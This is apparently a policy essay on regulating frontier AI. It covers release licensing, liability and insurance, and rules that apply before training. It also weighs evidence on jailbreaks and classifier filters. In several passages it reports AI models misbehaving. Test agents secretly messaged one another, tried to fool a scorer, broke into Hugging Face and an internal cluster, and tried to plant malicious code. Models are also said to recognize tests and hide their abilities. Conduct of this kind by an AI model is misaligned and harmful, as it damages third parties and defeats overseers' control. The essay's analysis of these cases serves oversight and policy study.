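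The argument from context can still hold as models get stronger, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. The outcome then depends on whether defenders or attackers find a flaw first. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to give defenders early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to do it, because a developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something useful to hackers. But the warning is early only if testing happens before release and leaves defenders time to act. Their recommendation is therefore compatible with a duty to test and disclose, and might even justify a short delay.

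### Objections to licences

Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against licensing in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They opposed requiring a licence to build a model, so only part of their argument applies to a rule about release. They argued that criminals would ignore the rule and that governments would have to monitor data centers to catch them, which would get harder as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the most capable open models of 2023, took 60 days on 384 graphics processors, or about $800,000 at the cheapest cloud price they list.

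They conceded that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most. That concession matters, because a few years is a long time for a hospital replacing old software, and for anyone who wants the defenses described below in place before dangerous models are cheap. A licence to release is also easier to enforce than a licence to train, because a company cannot sell a product to the public in secret.

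They also worried about concentration. If a few licensed firms supply the models behind thousands of applications, one flaw exposes all of them, and the firms gain influence over what people may say to a chatbot and over the officials who regulate it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) supports the point about officials with the history of broadcast licensing. Its author chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, when the agency oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He recalls that broadcasters gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop the public-interest conditions attached to their licences. Meanwhile, unlicensed operators used cheap transmitters to broadcast anyway. One station that the FCC shut down consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. He expects openly available models to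 make AI licensing similarly easy to evade.

The former chairman would set standards for effects and apply them to everyone, as a building code requires a house to withstand an earthquake without dictating how to drive a nail. His favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy that gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet the FCC's limits on interference. The example partly undercuts his argument, because a manufacturer has to meet those limits before the toy goes on sale. In the terms used here, they are a mandatory standard, which is a kind of gate. The standard works for toys because an engineer can measure interference on a bench, but Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can measure misuse that way. The former chairman, too, supports regulation, and he wants a new federal agency with real enforcement powers.

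Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on Guha and colleagues' work, also argues that a licensing system would offer no protection during the months or years needed to set up a dedicated agency and agree on criteria for judging models.

### Tools for use after release

Acting after release can still prevent harm, because some tools work while a misuser is still preparing and others block the last step.

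Adverse-event reporting comes from medicine, where companies and doctors report side effects that appear once a drug is in general use. An AI developer might similarly have to tell the government that several accounts had tried to build ransomware with its model. Officials who received similar reports from other companies could then recognize a campaign that no single firm would notice. The Stanford brief recommends adverse-event reporting and audits by outside examiners under government oversight. Both would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a large increase in staff. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor misuse and report it. This would not cover people who download a model and misuse it at home, since they would have to report themselves.

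Prosecuting misuse requires little new law. Fraud is a crime whether or not a chatbot wrote the letter, and the Brookings article quotes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, saying, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Narayanan and Kapoor think that catching misuse afterwards is much easier than refusing it when the request is made. An investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account and may have an actual attack to compare them with, whereas a filter has to judge each request as it arrives. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, distinguish how severe a penalty is from how certain it is, which matters because a long sentence will not deter someone who does not expect to be caught.

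The most distinctive part of this view is defense at the point of harm, which Curl and Rozenshtein call armoring the sheep, as opposed to defanging the wolves. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Social media companies can look for fake accounts, and software companies can fix flaws. In biology, companies that make DNA can screen orders. Someone who wants a virus but has no sample may try to order its genetic sequence, and the company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The screening works equally well whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot or a textbook.

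In a footnote, Guha and colleagues ask whether open models, laboratories able to make pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials will multiply fastest. If it is models, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may be more effective. The MIT study that caused the alarm also shows where such controls can fail, because the chatbots named DNA companies unlikely to screen orders and advised anyone without the skills to hire a contract laboratory. Buyers can go to any supplier that does not screen, so a screening rule has to cover every supplier, including those abroad. Such a rule would also be a form of advance regulation, though it would apply to DNA instead of AI.

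One legal principle for choosing among these measures is to put the duty on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For phishing, that may be the email provider. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees growing agreement among scholars, with many caveats, that for AI it is usually the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that defense at the point of harm spreads the burden across society, because, for example, everyone now has to wonder whether a photograph is real. They believe developers ought to bear some of that burden, but admit that "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that."

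### Shavell's four conditions

Liability is the nearest thing to such a tool. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave an influential account of when the threat of a lawsuit controls a danger better than safety rules do. He named four considerations: whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing practice broadly made sense, because everyday accidents suit liability while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct rules.

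Developers know their models and safeguards far better than officials do, which seems to favor liability for AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that a jury has better information than a regulator because it decides after the system has failed in a particular way, when everyone can study how. But the danger of misuse also depends on the people who attempt it, and a government may know more about terrorist groups than any software company does.

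Liability can also make a developer prefer not to know about a model's risks, because a plaintiff could use an internal report that the model can help with a cyberattack to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks, and he concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggested that a legislature could require developers to investigate risks and count the investigation as evidence of care. It also described a problem similar to the winner's curse at an auction. Liability deters each company according to its own estimate of the danger, so the companies that most underestimate the danger will be the most eager to release.

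The threat of a lawsuit is weakest where the deployment safety problem is worst. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine that a company releases a powerful system without proper misuse testing or reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing American law. A company is usually liable only if it was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. A criminal's intervention used to be a good defense, but courts now tend to accept it only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned of such misuse for years. But courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and states may well disagree about AI as they do about guns.

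Victims can sue only if they know whom to sue. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. The first large group of lawsuits over chatbots, which Ramakrishnan describes, includes claims that chatbots led users to suicide. In those cases the family can find out which company's chatbot the user was talking to. A person attacked by a stranger who used AI has no record of which model the attacker used. Most cases also settle before judgment, so the courts would set standards of care slowly.

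Weil wants strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. Courts would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a new technical field, and developers would have a reason to invent new precautions instead of copying their competitors'. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, because a model benefits many people who pay the developer nothing, and a company that had to pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit might hold back useful products. Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits directly.

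Administrative cost is less decisive. A liability system costs money mainly when something goes wrong and somebody sues, while a regulator must also review harmless models. But there are few frontier models, so the reviews would be cheap compared with the delay they might cause. Trials are also expensive when both sides need expert witnesses to explain a model to a jury.

### Ability to pay

The remaining condition is that the developer can pay for the harm. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use a model to cause $10 billion of harm, and that a $5 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 billion divided by 1,000, or $10 million, so the precaution is worth buying. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would buy it. But a developer able to pay only $1 billion has an expected loss of $1 million, so on average it comes out $4 million ahead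 by skipping the precaution. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. In this example, any developer able to pay less than $5 billion has the same incentive.

The number of developers in that position can change quickly. Late in 2025, Trout asked which companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most coverage any company can buy from commercial insurers. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon obviously could, and many startups could not. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) he put at about $2 billion, might have gone bankrupt unless its investors stepped in. OpenAI's yearly revenue had grown from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it was losing billions of dollars a year. Trout could not say whether investors would respond to such a judgment by putting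 in more money or by trying to get out. As revenues grow, more startups will be able to pay $10 billion and so will have reason to buy the $5 million precaution.

Higher revenue does not help if the harm is larger still or a court is unlikely to make the developer pay.

| The developer's situation | Expected payment without the precaution | Worth spending $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $10 billion, and would certainly have to | $10 million | Yes |
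| Can pay only $1 billion | $1 million | No |
| Can pay in full, but has only a 1 in 4 chance of having to | $2.5 million | No |
| Can pay $50 billion toward a $1 trillion harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | No |

The third row is probably the most important for the leading companies now. A developer, however rich, saves money by skipping this precaution if it thinks the chance of having to pay is below 50%. In cases of misuse by strangers, it may often be right about that chance.

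Trout also doubts that AI companies' inability to pay for accidents was ever the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for customers and the overconfidence of young companies. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the subject, but this argument weakens the usual case for compulsory insurance.

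### Insurance and punitive damages

Insurance could fix the problem in the second row of the table. If the law required the smaller developer to carry $10 billion of coverage, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million without the precaution and could charge very little with it, so the developer would spend the $5 million. This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise the price is the same with or without it, and the developer, now insured against lawsuits, has even less reason to be careful.

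Weil would make coverage compulsory, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy affordable insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself could not release the model. He admits that this is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. In effect, it requires approval before release from an insurer that would lose its own money if it approved a dangerous model.

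The insurance market is not ready for this. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payment for any single claim. He proposes a law that would require insurance only for catastrophes and encourage the main developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may find such risks impossible to price. A 1957 American law required nuclear operators to carry insurance up to a limit and capped their liability at that amount. Weil opposes copying this for AI, because it would pass the cost of the worst outcomes to the public when nobody yet knows how to prevent them.

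His own solution for the worst outcomes is to punish near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the court would award each victim an extra $20 million. The developer pays for the risk after a near miss because, after an actual catastrophe, there might be no company left to pay or no working court.

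The jury would have to estimate that 0.2 percent. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same guess earlier and with less evidence. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm, so state courts or legislatures would have to change the rules. The award would also be too small if only one in ten equally dangerous systems revealed its danger through a small accident, because a developer deciding whether to release one would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To give the right incentive, the award would have to be ten times larger, or $20 billion, the size of judgment that Trout thought could bankrupt many startups.

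*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a more modest proposal. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer give some theoretical support for this exchange. They argue that when an innovation is worth more to society than to the company behind it, combining standards set in advance with lighter liability for those who comply can leave everyone better off. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that companies with this protection have less reason to do more than the standard requires, and the standards for AI are still immature. Protection from misuse lawsuits would also remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to prevent harm to third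 parties.

### Criminals, states and irreparable harm

Advocates of enforcement can concede the objection that the worst misusers are out of reach, because most of their tools place duties on someone else. A fraudster may live in a country that will not extradite him, a hostile government's hackers will ignore a summons, and a suicidal terrorist does not fear prison. But the police can visit a DNA supplier or a bank, and a repaired flaw keeps out foreign spies as well as local thieves. Approval before release has limits here too, since a state can train its own models or steal a company's. Weil accepts that private companies may be unable to protect their models from government hackers, and that this may call for direct rules and official help.

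Harm that money cannot repair is harder to address after release. Weil's near-miss damages depend on small accidents coming before large ones, and he concedes that they fail if developers can be confident that no small accident will come first. He also argues that if Chinese laboratories learned from a model Meta had published, and the competition led OpenAI to rush out something dangerous, no court would hold Meta responsible. He thinks this may justify regulating the open release of models directly. Lawsuits may also fail to address false election news, because it may injure everyone a little without injuring anyone enough to sue.

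Some of the lawyers who take liability most seriously do not want to rely on it alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and Ramakrishnan, who defended negligence law at length in 2026, still called regulation in advance urgent. He has in mind government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks, though not necessarily to veto a release. In a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell similarly concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators do not know enough and injurers often escape paying.

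The case for enforcing rules after release is strongest for harms that are frequent, limited and traceable, such as fraud and phishing, because defenders learn from each case and the losses are recoverable. It is weakest for a single disaster caused by someone nobody can find. For harms between these extremes, much depends on whether the misuser has to go through a step that someone can control. Biology, the favorite example of people who want models approved before release, may have a fairly good control point as long as terrorists have to order DNA from suppliers. Cyberattacks have no equivalent, because millions of people and companies each have to install the software fix. In both cases the defense has to be in place before a model that makes the attack easy is in general use, so a government that relies on defense needs to know what new models can do before their release.

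## The case for acting earlier than release

Advocates of approval and advocates of enforcement both tie regulation to a model's release. A third group thinks the danger begins earlier, while the model is still inside the company that built it. Someone might steal the model, an employee might misuse it, or it might do damage during training and testing. If they are right, even a strict check at release would not cover all of the risk.

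### METR's argument

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, is the clearest short statement of this view. METR, an independent organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, included its own past work among the efforts that focused too much on testing before release.

METR argued that testing a powerful AI model just before release can be too late, because the model can harm people who never use it, even before it leaves the company. Testing before sale makes sense for most products because the main danger is to the buyer. A car with bad brakes, for example, threatens hardly anyone until it is on the road. The same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

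METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could take the weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubted that the public wants a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. The model itself, working as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself using computer tools, could pursue goals its developer never intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or persuade people to help it. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent harm that has already happened inside the company.

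METR compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and companies that develop nuclear technology, which have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the technology. It also objected to secrecy, because a company that announces a model only at release has already imposed the risks of building it on people who knew nothing about it.

METR also argued in a footnote that training a model is much less reversible than releasing it. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or stop its staff from using it, which ends the risk from that use, but the trained weights can still be stolen even if nobody runs the model again. METR's claim holds for hosted models, but release is less reversible than training when the weights are downloadable, because a developer can delete a private file but cannot recall the public's copies.

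METR wanted developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do and to avoid building models that their precautions cannot handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to secure the weights they already have before training more powerful models, and to monitor what their employees and agents do with unreleased models. It asked companies to publish policies on when they will scale up and what they will disclose, backed by much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Companies could still keep some details private for security reasons.

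METR proposed better security and testing and disclosure duties that start earlier, none of which requires a regulator's permission. It also kept the test before release, which it considered probably necessary, because outsiders who abuse a public model for cybercrime are also a danger.

### Judging a finished model

Another argument for acting early is that a finished model is hard to judge. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) argues that an AI system's behavior in testing is not a reliable guide to how it will behave afterwards. In one of his older examples, a researcher wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated the quick ones. The organisms eventually reproduced faster anyway, because they had evolved to recognize the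 test environment and stop reproducing there. Selection was enough to produce this behavior without any planning by the organisms.

Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* applies the same worry to language models, which may come to recognize a test and hide what they can do. It adds that a company may deliberately build a dangerous model to study its defenses and never release it. And if future models keep learning while in use, the results of pre-release tests would gradually become outdated. Its author, David Janků, wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require guarantees of safety before development starts. Anderljung and colleagues had already discussed part of this approach, a licence for development, in 2023.

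The claim that nobody can judge a finished model supports regulation before training less than it seems to, because an unbuilt model is even harder to judge. A rule that applies before training must either use cruder criteria, such as the size of the training run or the kind of system planned, or set conditions that don't depend on judging the model, such as secure storage and monitoring. The second kind of rule seems easier to defend. Some of the Centre's evidence also points to problems that arise later. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its release, which is at least as good a reason to monitor models after release as it is to regulate them earlier. The LLaMA leak, which the Centre also cites, came after Meta had shared the weights outside the company.

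Korzekwa declined to propose an alternative because he was not sure which approaches were viable. He thought product-style rules might still be useful in combination with others. When he and METR were writing, they had few real cases of a model harming outsiders before its release, but that changed in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack flawed software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left off the filters that customers' requests pass through. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

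OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had managed to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

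Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks through an oversight by ExploitGym's designers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents tried to fool the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how it worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment, and a few refused to take part. The effort was also pointless, because the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform.

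The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

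In late May an OpenAI team had already seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff followed a security alert to a test in which agents were doing much the same, and let the test continue. Early in July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these events as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some should have triggered an earlier response.

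OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, locked away the research model's weights, and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If the monitors raise a severe alert, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

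The outside investigation has limits. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their findings, although they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were outside their remit. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read it. They also did not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, although The Decoder reported that METR had earlier urged investigations of such incidents to try to trace the behavior to particular training runs.

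Other testers found similar cases when they looked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems after a setup error left the models connected to the internet. The *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

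### What a rule at release would have missed

A licence to release would not have applied to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. But Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the incident made lawmakers keener on mandatory testing before deployment, as well as incident reporting and a power to order shutdowns.

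The agents got out during tests with the filters off, and a regulator needs such tests to learn the worst a model can do. A law that requires more of these tests without specifying how to contain them could make this kind of accident more frequent. The British case is a warning because the tester was a government body whose job is to find dangers before they reach the public.

METR's minimum, testing before widespread internal use, would not have been enough either, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used this model and the harm came from the test. METR's advice on monitoring and security suits this case much better. OpenAI also found that unauthorized cooperation between agents had started during training runs in May and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which gives some support for extending regulation to training.

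These events are much weaker evidence about the deployment safety problem, because no customer misused a model and nobody needed a jailbreak. OpenAI calculated afterwards that the instructions and software around its public product could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same tests, and Anthropic said that its release safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies were assessing their own products in hindsight, and their assessments concern agents that had strayed from their tasks. Someone deliberately trying to beat a filter is harder to stop. If the companies are right, a model can be more dangerous inside the laboratory than in its released form.

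No one stole a model, and no employee turned one against the public, so two of METR's three dangers remain hypothetical on this evidence. Observers disagree about how alarming the third now looks. According to *‘Significant loss of control’* in the Hindustan Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the episode a significant loss of control and warned that the next one could happen in financial markets. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. The record partly supports her, since much of what failed was ordinary security work, including an alert that staff looked into and then let pass.

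It is also unclear whether governments need new rules for such cases. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's existing law on unfair competition and accused it of creating a public nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) gives the penalty sought as $2,500 per violation. Even if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a separate violation, the total would be $1.75 million, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments, which could matter more. Such an order would regulate internal use, but only after the damage had occurred.

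### Why release still matters

Defenders of a check at release can answer that release multiplies the number of people able to misuse a model. Suppose one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack if they could. The expected number of attackers is then 0.002 among 2,000 employees with access and 100 among 100 million customers. Employees may have the model without its filters, so each could do more harm, but an average employee would have to be 50,000 times as dangerous as an average customer for the two groups to pose equal risk. A company can also vet its staff and log what they do.

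The arithmetic holds for misuse by people. It is less helpful for theft, because one thief can pass the weights to any number of others, and it does not apply to a model that causes harm unprompted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its July tests, and 700 of those agents attacked another company without anyone on its staff needing to be malicious.

Internal problems are at least easier to stop. By 23 July, four days after the alert, OpenAI had shut down the research model and related models, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. It could do this because every copy was on machines it controlled.

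Rules on internal use would have drawbacks. They would cover experiments that never become products, and officials would have to see inside companies to enforce them. But a government could require secure storage and monitoring from the start of training and still decide separately, at release, who may use the model. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise wants safeguards for both public releases and risky uses behind closed doors. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including openly available ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and that some people will use them for deliberate attacks, which is a reason to keep both kinds of safeguard.

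## How well refusals, filters and fine-tuning controls hold

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that the safeguards on a released model sometimes fail. They disagree about whether a developer that tries hard can make failures rare and difficult to cause. The case for blocking releases depends on the claim that developers can't.

If Anderljung and colleagues were right in 2023, attackers should keep getting through with modest effort however much developers spend, because each repair sends people looking for another gap. If early safeguards were weak mostly for lack of engineering, successful attacks should get harder as developers put in more work, and should stay hard when new models come out. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about context, filters should work fairly well on subjects that almost nobody has an honest reason to ask about, and poorly where a criminal's request looks like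 everyone else's. METR's worry about models inside the laboratory applies in every case, since a filter on customers' requests cannot stop someone from stealing a model or a test from getting out of control.

### The evidence in 2023

Four papers from the second half of 2023 tested safeguards on models that developers have since replaced. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports getting GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude to comply with every request in a collection of unsafe prompts from the developers' own testing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes jailbreaks built using openly available models that also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 84 percent of the time, but on Claude only about 2 percent of the time. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users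 Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents through OpenAI's paid interface, removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and that ordinary harmless examples weakened refusals too. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports removing GPT-4's refusals with 340 examples and a 95 percent success rate.

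*Jailbroken* came out in the same week of July 2023 as *Frontier AI Regulation*. The other three papers appeared between the end of July and November, so they could not have supported the deployment-safety claim when Anderljung and colleagues first published it. They are better read as early tests of a prediction, which their results largely supported. But all four papers mainly tested refusal training, which is only one layer of defense, and developers have since put most of their effort into others.

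### How the newer filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to avoid relying on the model's own refusals. One filter reads the user's request before the model answers. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every word or piece of a word, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. This lets the service show text to the user immediately instead of waiting until the answer is finished.

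The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that say which subjects are allowed and which are not. The rules on chemical weapons allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbid acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Software then translates and rewords them and mixes in known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the filters on the results and on harmless conversations supplied by contractors. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real users to supply them.

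Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it wanted to stop amateurs from making chemical weapons. Amateurs need help with many steps and cannot tell whether the chemistry is right, so they need a method that gets detailed, correct answers to nearly every question.

To test a prototype filter, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced testers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six in about as much detail as that model. One apparent success resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after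 the filter had flagged it.

The prototype refused far too many innocent requests to be a product. Anthropic then built a more tolerant version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks that were not in the filters' training data. The model refused 14 percent of them without the filters and more than 95 percent with them. The filters raised the share of requests refused on Anthropic's Claude service by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer by 23.7 percent. The thousands of hours of human attacks were directed at the prototype, not at this later version with the tolerable refusal rate.

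Blocking 95 percent of attempts also gives less protection than it seems to. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 60 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a weak attacker may fail 60 times for the same reason. This is partly why testers now tend to measure how long it takes to find a method that keeps working.

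### A year of repairs

By January 2026 Anthropic's own researchers had found ways around the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found four jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average, that got the model to answer every test question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The two filters read the request and the answer separately, so they could miss an exchange that was plainly harmful when read as a whole. The researchers replaced them with one filter that reads the answer together with the request.

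That filter took about 50 percent more computation to run, so the researchers added a probe to reduce its use. The probe is a small formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It checks all traffic and sends the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent, to the larger filter, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because an innocent request it flags only gets a closer look.

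Each design went through a bounty program with eight questions on the same kinds of weapon. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the questions.

| Design | Testers' queries | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Customers' requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
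| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter first, larger filter for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the new filter uses only a few percent of the compute its predecessor did, which removes one of the main commercial reasons for leaving it out. The refusal rate is also low. On a service that handled 100 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05 percent would mean 50,000 refusals, some of them justified, compared with about 380,000 at the rate Anthropic reported in 2025. The version of the old design in the table already refused only 0.073 percent, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

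The gain in security is less certain. At the old design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average. If the new design were no better, testers would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time by luck, assuming discoveries are independent. The bounty rules and the protected models also changed between rounds. The single success against the newest design took 30 hours, close to the 33-hour average for the design before it.

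More importantly, a bounty program cannot show what the best attackers would do. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, for which the program had found none. The experts needed considerable effort and automated tools. The final design got through an estimated 1,736 hours of bounty testing, which is good evidence that it stops the kind of people who join such programs.

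Attackers who get through may also get worse answers from the model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, but 32.3 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another. For an amateur who cannot check the answers, that loss could matter as much as a refusal. But the loss varied so much between the two jailbreaks that the researchers expected attackers to find others that reduced performance less.

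### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute works with AI companies to attack their safeguards and tells them what it finds. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

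The testers' effort rose steeply, however. Against one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness. Against another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. Both tests were about biological weapons. The institute did not name the systems, so some of the fortyfold difference may be due to differences between companies rather than between model generations. The institute expected novices to need far longer than its experts, and warned that getting a model to comply doesn't necessarily lead to harm, since the answers may be wrong or too technical for the person who asked.

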